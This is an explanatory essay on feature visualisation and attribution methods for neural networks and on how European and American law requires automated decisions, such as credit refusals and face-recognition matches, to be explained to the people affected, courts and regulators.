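# Feature Visualisation and Attribution: Explaining Neural Network Decisions to Lawyers, Judges and Auditors

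## What is there to explain in a neural network's decision?

Feature visualisation and attribution are two families of methods for explaining what neural networks do. A neural network is a function with many numerical weights that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a score or a label. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over a large set of examples, so nobody chooses them individually. Feature visualisation makes pictures of the patterns that parts of a network respond to. Attribution scores how much each part of one input contributed to one output. For an image, these scores are usually shown as a heat map over it, called a saliency map. Engineers developed these methods largely for their own use in finding faults in networks. But lawyers, judges, jurors, regulators and auditors, most of whom have no training in machine learning, also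 have to review decisions that networks made or helped to make, and these pictures and scores are among the explanations available to them.

### A face match

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran images of him through a face recognition system and reported "a 93% match on facial features" with Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. The figure went into a warrant application, a judge signed the warrant in August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. This account comes from the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), which gives the plaintiff's side.

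Anyone reviewing that warrant would want to know why the system picked Dillon and what the 93% measured. The system converts each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and measures how close two templates are. It then returns the closest candidates from a database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The percentage expresses closeness on the system's own scale and, as the complaint stresses, is not the probability that two photographs show the same person. If the culprit is not in the database, the system still ranks one of the wrong candidates first.

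The question "why Dillon in particular?" is much harder to answer. The complaint calls the software only "AI", but neural networks now typically compute the templates, so it helps to see what kind of object the reviewer is asking about.

### One unit, worked through

Imagine a lender with the smallest possible network, a single unit. A unit takes in some numbers and puts out one number, its activation. This one takes in an applicant's yearly income and existing debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars. It multiplies the income by 2 and the debts by −4, adds the two results together, and adds a constant of 3. If the total is negative, the activation is zero; otherwise the activation is the total. The multipliers 2 and −4 are the weights. For an applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 the sum is

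(2 × 3) − (4 × 2) + 3 = 1.

The network has only one unit, so that unit's activation is also the output score. The lender approves applications that score 3 or more, so this applicant gets no loan.

The gradient is how fast the output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. Here it is 2 for income and −4 for debts, so another $100 of debt, which is 0.01 on the lender's scale, lowers the score by 0.04. Gradients can mislead even in a network this small. Someone with an income of $20,000 and the same debts has a total of −1, so their score is zero, and it stays at zero with $100 more or less debt. The gradient for debts is therefore zero, although this applicant would have got the loan with half the debts.

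Real networks have many units arranged in layers. Units in the first layer take in the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Units in each later layer take in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The output may be one score for each possible label or, in face recognition, the template. A feature is the pattern that a unit or a combination of units responds to. In image networks, the early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and later ones to things like eyes or wheels.

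Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network examples with known answers, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. This is the same calculation as the gradient above, applied to weights instead of inputs. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the cycle a great many times. Nothing in the cycle checks whether a pattern is a proper reason for the answer. If the defaulters in the records happened to cluster in one postcode, and the network's inputs include postcodes, the weights will probably come to reflect that pattern. A pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data without being a proper reason for it is called a spurious cue.

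### Why not just print the weights?

For the one-unit lender, printing the weights is a good explanation. They show that debt counts against an applicant twice as much as the same amount of income counts in their favour, and anyone can check this.

This stops working almost as soon as there is a second layer. We can interpret a weight of −4 on "debts" because we know what debts are, but we can't interpret a weight of −4 on the activation of unit 211 until somebody has found out what unit 211 responds to, which depends on the layer below. The size of a weight also doesn't show its importance. If we take a unit like the lender's in the middle of a network, multiply its constant and incoming weights by ten, and divide the weights on its activation in the next layer by ten, every output stays exactly the same, but the printout looks quite different. The number of weights is another obstacle,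 since ten million weights, printed five hundred to a page, would fill twenty thousand pages. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, observe that networks with millions of weights are common, and that inspecting the steps of the calculation does not explain a decision, whereas with a simple decision tree it would.

When European lawmakers were settling their data protection rules, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) questioned whether anyone could hope to explain the weights of a network with many layers. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) reaches a similar view from the legal side, using the case of a borrower who was refused a loan. Even if the company had handed over its source code, weights and training data, the borrower would have had nothing to act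 on.

The weights are still useful to the other side in a dispute, since whoever holds them can run the network, change the input and run it again. But reading the weights themselves is close to useless, which is why explanation methods exist.

### Four things "why?" can mean

*What has the network learned in general?* For the toy lender, the answer is the rule about income and debts. For the Florida system, it would be an account of which patterns in faces its units respond to, and whether some of them respond to lighting or camera angle instead. Feature visualisation addresses this question. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, makes the distinction that most later writers follow. Feature visualisation generates examples of what a network, or some part of it, responds to, while attribution studies which part of a given example is responsible for the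 network's response. The part of the network can be one unit at one position in the image, a channel (the same unit repeated at every position), or the score for a whole class such as "dog". The article also warns that some earlier papers used "feature visualization" to mean attribution, so a reviewer reading older material should check which one is meant.

Some units respond to more than one kind of object. The Distill article shows a unit in GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A saliency map for that unit over one photograph of a cat would not show that it also responds to cars.

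Attribution identifies which parts of an input moved the output, compared with a reference input called the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000 and scores 7. The refused applicant scored 1, six points lower. Two of those points come from the lower income and four from the higher debts. In a large network the contributions are much harder to separate, and different methods divide them differently. The complaint in Dillon's case alleges that the search used an officer's phone photographs of a computer screen, so the matching question for him is whether his place on the list owed more to the shape of the suspect's face or to shadow and screen glare.

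A correct explanation of how a network decides in general can be misleading about a particular decision. Górski gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but credit history determined the outcome for one applicant.

*What would have changed the output?* A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. The refused applicant would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt, or with $10,000 more income. Many combinations of smaller changes to both would also have worked, so whoever writes the explanation chooses which one the applicant sees. Some counterfactuals don't help the applicant get a loan. In Górski's example, an applicant learns that they would have been approved if they were 50 or younger. They can't act on this, except perhaps by suing for age discrimination.

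Attribution and counterfactuals can disagree about which input mattered most, even in a network with one unit. Debts account for four of the six missing points and income for only two, yet raising income alone to the average would have brought the score to 3 and secured the loan. If a lawyer asks "but for the low income, would the application have succeeded?", the answer is yes, even though income accounts for less of the shortfall than debts do.

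*Was the decision justified?* The arithmetic cannot answer this question. Someone can know exactly how the lender's unit produced a 1 and still think that the rule is foolish or that the bank should not have used it. Ras and colleagues make the general point that understanding how a network reached an outcome does not commit anyone to accepting it as valid.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), by a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, offers a legal definition of explanation to compare with these four. It proposes that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced or settled the output. To do that, the explanation must answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking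 cases came out differently or two different ones the same. The paper illustrates the first question with child custody, where a court wants to confirm that the child's interests counted, and the second with race in college admissions, where the same information can have proper and improper uses. Attribution helps answer the first question, counterfactuals help answer the second, and the third takes some of both. The paper deliberately leaves out what the network has learned in general, on the grounds that laying out the rules a system follows is not what people usually mean by explaining a decision. On this definition, a feature visualisation does not explain any decision, though it can still be evidence about the network that made it.

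Lawyers and philosophers disagree about what needs to be justified. Górski wants the individual decision justified by the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument connecting them to the result. He borrows an old distinction between how somebody arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Nobody expects a judgment to come with a record of the judge's neurons firing, he notes, yet technical explanation methods offer roughly that. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats justification as the broader question of whether using the model at all is defensible, for everyone subject to it. It divides that question into an epistemic part (is the output reliable?) and a moral part (is its use fair and legitimate?), and treats reliability as more or less a precondition for fairness.

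A reviewer needs both levels. In Dillon's case, a reviewer would ask whether the system was reliable on dim photographs of a screen and whether the police had enough evidence to arrest him. The courts have begun to deal with the second question. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss another man's suit over an arrest for cheque fraud, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). That arrest allegedly lacked other evidence, which a saliency map of the match would not have supplied.

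### Faithful and plausible

For the one-unit lender, the explanation and the computation are the same three lines of arithmetic. Feature visualisations and attributions of larger networks are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. They are not part of the network's own computation, so they can describe it incorrectly.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computed, and plausible if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often fail to distinguish the two. They illustrate the difference with a kind of system in which a second program learns from explanations that people have written, then composes a similar text for each of the network's outputs. If a bank attached such a program to its network, the program might well give a plausible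 but unfaithful explanation for refusing a loan, such as "existing debts too high", because loan officers write that, even if the network had relied on the postcode.

Their other example, which they describe as fictional, is more unsettling. The explanation is a heat map over a text, which highlights random meaningful words when the network's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the maps than without them, because a silly-looking map is a sign of a wrong answer. Yet every map is false about what the network used. A vendor could truthfully report that its explanations improve users' decisions, but a court could not tell from that whether the explanations are faithful.

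Jacovi and Goldberg worry in particular about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this setting. That seems right, because a judge is more likely to question an explanation that looks absurd.

Asking the system to explain itself does not solve the problem. Language models can write out plausible step-by-step reasoning before they answer, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that such a text is at best a selective account, because the model computes along many paths at once and a single narrative can capture at most one of them. Another option is to use only models simple enough to read, like the toy lender. This is appealing where it is possible, but Jacovi and Goldberg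 caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. Researchers once made this claim about attention weights, which are numbers inside language networks that govern how much the processing of one word draws on the others, but later experiments cast doubt on it.

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. When a judge or a volunteer in an experiment finds an explanation convincing, that shows only that it is plausible. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from testing the network itself, for instance by deleting the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

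Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. Researchers have not settled how to measure that. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. An expert witness who tells a court that an explanation is faithful should therefore expect to be asked which test it passed, and on which model.

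## What does the law require an explanation to do?

Legal duties to explain serve different purposes. Some let a person understand and challenge a decision, some let a court judge whether evidence is reliable, and some let an authority check that a company is following the rules. An explanation that is good for one purpose may be useless for another. An applicant refused by the toy lender needs a few sentences she can act on, while an auditor of the same lender needs the formula and a record of how often it misjudges borrowers.

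### Letting a person understand and challenge a decision

The leading European case began with a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, citing Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The authority ordered the agency to provide this information, and the agency went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect. It lost in 2019.

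According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had given CK a score and explained that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. That score showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough for a bill of €10 a month. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling.

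CK challenged the City's decision before an administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert said it should disclose the data it used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that this information was true. The Vienna court worried that without such a check the right would be worthless, since a company could give false information. It referred the case to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts.

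On 27 February 2025, the Court held (case C-203/22) that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" come close to what engineers mean by "faithful". A plausible story about how credit agencies generally work would not be enough. The Court also held that the agency must explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it showed CK.

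The Court did not adopt the expert's list, however. Sending someone "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" does not satisfy the duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to be intelligible because Article 22 of the GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. It added that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. A bank whose network has ten million weights must therefore find a way to explain its decisions other than printing the weights.

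According to the English text of the judgment, the person must come to understand which personal data went into the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release isn't binding, and the language of the case was German, so a lawyer who wants to rely on the added words should check the German text of the judgment.

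The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court didn't use the term. But the judgment leaves open how large a change the company has to consider. The toy lender could truthfully tell the applicant who scored zero that $100 less debt would have made no difference, but it would be much more useful to tell them that half the debts would have got them the loan. An attribution alone doesn't show what would have turned the refusal into an approval.

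Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data cannot decide for itself what to withhold. It must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally ruled out access where a trade secret was at stake is incompatible with the GDPR. The Court did not say that CK herself must be able to verify the explanation. In practice, a judge or an official may have to check it using a formula that CK never sees, and may understand that formula no better than she would.

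### Who owes the explanation, and since when?

CK was refused a phone contract after an agency scored her. The agency could have said that it only produced the score, and the phone operator that it didn't know how the score was produced. The Court of Justice had already largely closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023), a case about a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. The agency must then provide the explanation.

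The GDPR right is strongest for decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the lender can argue that Article 22 does not apply. Two newer EU laws cover more of these mixed decisions.

The first is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can demand human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. This includes the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a review. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so in December 2026 the right is only a few weeks old. It is probably the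 most useful European provision for a refused borrower, because the lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign off the score.

The other is Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a "high-risk" system used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC (2026), the European consumer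 organisation, campaigned for the article and insists that the explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

Attribution could help explain the main elements of the decision, at least if the score determined it. It can't explain the role of the system, because it doesn't show whether loan officers ever depart from the score. One would learn that from the bank's files.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so read literally it has applied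 since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

Article 111(2), which the same regulation amended, is a further obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030. The exemption has no exceptions apart from the Act's outright bans, so read literally it also covers Article 86. Courts may read it more narrowly, but someone refused credit in December 2026 would still do better to rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

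### The American list of reasons

Lenders in the United States have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. The duty isn't specific to AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

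The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Otherwise, it requires less than the Court of Justice does. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

It also describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of that average. Both are attributions with a baseline, described long before the current attribution methods existed.

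The choice between the two can change the answer. Take the toy lender's refused applicant again, with an income of $30,000, debts of $20,000 and a score of 1. Compared with the average applicant she lost four points on debts and two on income, so the principal reason is her debts. Now suppose that applicants who only just pass have, on average, an income of $60,000 and debts of $30,000, which gives

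(2 × 6) − (4 × 3) + 3 = 3.

Against this baseline she is six points behind on income and four points ahead on debts, so her income is now the principal reason and her debts aren't a reason. Both notices would be accurate and follow the commentary. But an applicant who received the first might spend a year paying off debts that the second would not have listed as a reason.

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex to understand. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so anyone citing a circular should first check that it hasn't been withdrawn. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circular. The statute imposes it, the regulation sets out the details, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

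### Letting a court judge whether evidence is reliable

When a party presents a machine's output in court, the judge must decide whether to rely on it. In a well-known American case, a court did so with very little explanation.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed Eric Loomis's prison sentence. The sentencing judge had seen a report that rated Loomis high-risk, produced by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because it prevented him from challenging the calculation.

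The court upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and the criminal record that went into the score, and that the judge had no more information than he did. But it ruled that a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings, including that the weighting is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

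The warnings are about the tool in general, and nobody had to explain Loomis's own score. Checking the inputs is worthwhile, because records contain errors, but it does not show how the score is calculated. The toy lender's applicant could confirm that her income and debts were recorded exactly without learning that debts count double. It is also hard to see why a defendant should be reassured that the judge does not know how the score was calculated either. The European position after *Dun & Bradstreet* is stronger on this point, because the court can at least demand to see what the company is keeping secret.

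Expert evidence at trial faces a stricter test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping out unreliable scientific testimony. Judges consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Many states follow *Daubert*, but some still rely mainly on general acceptance.

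None of these factors requires an account of what happens inside the machine. A court could admit the output of a network that nobody can explain if good tests show that the network is accurate under the conditions of the case. For the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case, the most useful evidence would be how often the system returns the wrong person when the search image is a phone photograph of a screen. A saliency map showing that the network relied on his nose and eyes would not provide that error rate.

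If a party offers the map as evidence, with an expert testifying that it shows why the system chose Dillon, the map has to pass the test too. The judge would want to know whether anyone has checked this mapping method on this kind of network, and how often it points to the wrong region. These are again questions about faithfulness, but here the party offering the map has the burden of proof, and showing that the method produces convincing pictures shouldn't be enough to meet it.

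However, the *Daubert* standard doesn't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or passes sentence, because Rule 1101 exempts those proceedings from most of the federal rules of evidence, including Rule 702. Even in a federal court, then, neither the match in Dillon's warrant nor the score in Loomis's report would have had to meet that standard at the stage where it caused harm.

At trial, a party might avoid Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, by offering a machine's output without an expert witness. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. As of December 2026, it is not in force. Under the usual procedure, the Supreme Court must send a new rule to Congress by 1 May for it to take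 effect that December, so Rule 707 could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Like *Daubert*, it would require reliability but not an explanation, although a party that cannot explain its system may find reliability harder to show.

### Letting an authority check compliance

Authorities can ask for much more information than individuals can, and they have much less need for a concise explanation. Article 58 of the GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work from the company that makes a decision and from those that process data on its behalf.

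The AI Act will add standing documentation requirements. Article 11 and Annex IV require providers of high-risk systems to document each system's design, logic, parameters and performance. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that help the deployer interpret the output and keep a human in charge. These articles have been postponed and will apply from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

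The 2026 amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees AI on very large online platforms and many systems built on general-purpose models. It can order operators to provide both access to their systems and explanations of them, appoint outside experts to help, and fine those who supply incorrect or misleading information. Having both access and explanations is valuable because the office can check an operator's explanation by running the system.

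### Which methods fit the AI Act?

The Act doesn't name a method for meeting these duties, so a company has to choose one. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to rank the candidates. They searched 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and selected ten that work on many kinds of model and appear in at least ten surveys.

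They then translated the Act into properties that an explanation should have. On their reading, an Article 86 explanation should name all the inputs that influenced the output and no others, stay much the same when the input changes trivially, be short, and resist manipulation to some extent. Technical documentation can be long but must be complete and detailed. The team scored each method from 1 to 5 on each property, based on the published literature. ChatGPT supplied the first estimates, and the researchers later changed all of them. They averaged the scores, giving less weight to properties that the Act only partly requires, and excluded methods of the wrong type. For example, a method that describes only average behaviour can't explain an individual refusal.

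SHAP scored highest for all three groups of provisions. It is an attribution method that uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the inputs. For Article 86, it scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, and 0.67 for RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to select rules.

The ranking is shaky below first place. Anchors comes second despite the lowest possible mark for stability, which the researchers themselves classify as mandatory, because its top mark for brevity offsets this in the average. A borrower who received one rule in March and a different one in April for the same refusal would have good reason to complain. Applying the published formula to the published scores also puts DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations, in an exact tie with RuleSHAP, yet DiCE is missing from the top three.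 The omission matters because the Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in CK's case.

Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores compare these ten methods with one another and do not prove that any of them complies with the Act. The ranking hardly changed when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the 1-to-5 marks, which involve most of the judgement. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness assume an exact calculation, but people often use approximations, which can be less faithful. The list of properties is also an interpretation, since Article 86 requires only that explanations be "clear and meaningful". The ten methods don't include saliency maps or feature visualisation, so the ranking doesn't show whether a picture could ever satisfy the Act.

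| Duty, and status in December 2026 | Who explains to whom | What the explanation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), in force | Company responsible for the automated decision, to the person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8), due to apply since 20 November 2026 | Lender to consumer | The credit assessment, including the logic, risks and effects of automated processing |
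| AI Act Article 86, not postponed but of doubtful use before December 2027 | Deployer to the person affected | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, in force | Lender to refused applicant | Specific principal reasons |
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin | Author of the pre-sentence report to the judge | General limitations of the risk tool |
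| Rule 702 and *Daubert*, in force | Party offering expert evidence, to the judge | Why the method is reliable, and reliably applied in this case |
| Proposed Rule 707, not in force | Party offering machine output without an expert, to the judge | The same as under Rule 702 |
| AI Act Articles 11, 13 and 14, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Provider to authorities and deployers | Design, logic, performance, limits, and how to interpret the output |

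## How is a picture of what a network has learned made?

A company that has to document its system, or an expert witness who has to describe one in court, can use pictures from feature visualisation to show what the network has learned. Most of these pictures come from activation maximisation, a search for an input that makes a chosen part of the network as active as possible. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a certain angle. With an artificial network, the gradient shows how to change an image to make the chosen part more active, so nobody has to try images one by one.

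### Activation maximisation step by step

1. Choose a target, such as one unit, a whole channel, or the score for the class "dog".
2. Start with an image of random noise.
3. Run the network and compute the gradient of the target's activation for every pixel of the image.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and go back to step 3.

The program stops after a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, and the final image is the picture. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes.

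A simple case is a unit that takes in two pixels, with weights 3 and −4 and no constant. We measure brightness from mid-grey, so a positive number means a bright pixel and a negative number a dark one. For an image x = (x₁, x₂), the activation is 3x₁ − 4x₂, or w·x for short, where w = (3, −4). Doubling x doubles the activation, so the search for the image with the highest activation would never end without a limit. We therefore search only images x that have length 1 when drawn as an arrow.

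Suppose the search starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, −4) whatever the image. Adding a tenth of it gives (1.3, −0.4), and shrinking that back to length 1 gives about (0.96, −0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next two rounds reach 4.56 and 4.80. The search settles at (0.6, −0.8), where the activation is

(3 × 0.6) + (4 × 0.8) = 5.

Of all images of length 1, the one that activates this unit most is the unit's own weights divided by 5, which appears as a bright pixel next to a dark one. The activation equals the length of the weights w, which is 5, times the length of the image x, times the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine is largest when w and x point the same way. For this unit, the picture therefore represents the weights as faithfully as printing them would.

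With more layers, the gradient depends on the current image, so the search can end at an image that no small change would improve, even though a very different image would activate the target more. Repeating the search from different noise is a weak check, because such runs often end in similar pictures, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

The picture also depends on whether the target is a class's raw score or its probability. Image classifiers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. According to *Feature Visualization*, the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes, and raw scores give better-looking pictures. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to raise the raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably also activate "impala" strongly. If the dispute is about why a system chose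 one label over a similar one, a picture of the raw score may not show the difference.

### Why the plain procedure gives noise

On a real image network, these four steps usually produce an image that people can't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show one made for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier. People see only fine-grained noise, but the network classifies the image as a bell pepper.

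Engineers call such patterns high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, such as broad areas of sky or skin. Nobody fully understands why the search produces the fine patterns, though there are partial explanations. *Feature Visualization* suggests that layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. This fits a later observation in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the technique to the image generator Stable Diffusion. There the plain procedure gave clear pictures for early layers, where the gradient passes through only a few layers on its way back to the image.

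Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, offer another hypothesis. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the units for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, and those for the finest edges only 5.4. For fine detail to affect the next layer, the weights applied to it there probably have to be larger. The gradient calculation multiplies by the same weights, so it would exaggerate changes in fine detail.

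The network really does respond strongly to the noisy image, so the noise isn't a mistake in the calculation. In a sense, the image is the most faithful answer to the question "what activates this target most?", but it doesn't help anyone understand how the network responds to photographs. To get a readable picture, an engineer has to restrict the search to images that look more natural, and that restriction doesn't come from the network.

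### What each remedy adds

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies. The program maximises the activation minus a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, or it blurs the image slightly as it goes. This makes the picture smoother but also suppresses real edges, so the picture may not show a fine texture that a unit responds to.

Somebody also has to choose the strength of the penalty. Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other rules, which shrink extreme pixel values, blank out faint pixels, and blank out pixels that contribute little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four. The four combinations give noticeably different pictures for the class "gorilla", some dense and others showing only sparse outlines. This is a sensible way to explore a network, but if an expert witness chose the settings because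 they gave the most recognisable gorilla, a court should be careful about treating the likeness as evidence of what the network has learned.

With *random shifts and rotations*, the program moves the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the target after being moved can build up. In *Feature Visualization*, each of the 2,560 steps includes a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5%, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second, smaller shift. This adds the assumption that exact position and angle don't matter, which is reasonable for photographs of dogs but less obviously so for passport photographs, in which every face is upright and centred.

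A third remedy is to optimise in Fourier space. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from very broad to very fine, and the program can adjust the waves instead of the pixels. It scales them so that the fine ones no longer dominate each step. *Feature Visualization* also adjusts for how colours occur together in the training photographs. These changes alter the route of the search but not which images are best, though in practice the search may stop at a different image. The article leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the search or also favours certain pictures. The technique adds less outside influence than a penalty does, but the scaling and the colour statistics still come from outside the network.

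The most powerful remedy is a learned prior. Engineers train a second network, a generator, to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic image, and then search for the list whose image activates the target most. In one version by Nguyen and colleagues, the list has 4,096 numbers. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion as the generator and searches for a text prompt instead. The pictures can look like photographs, but the generator adds details based on what it has learned about how things look. For a unit that responds only to black and white stripes, it might produce a whole zebra standing in grass.

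If the vendor of the face recognition system in Robert Dillon's case were to make such pictures with a generator trained only on portraits, they would probably all show faces, even for a unit that responded to screen glare. The pictures might well falsely reassure a judge.

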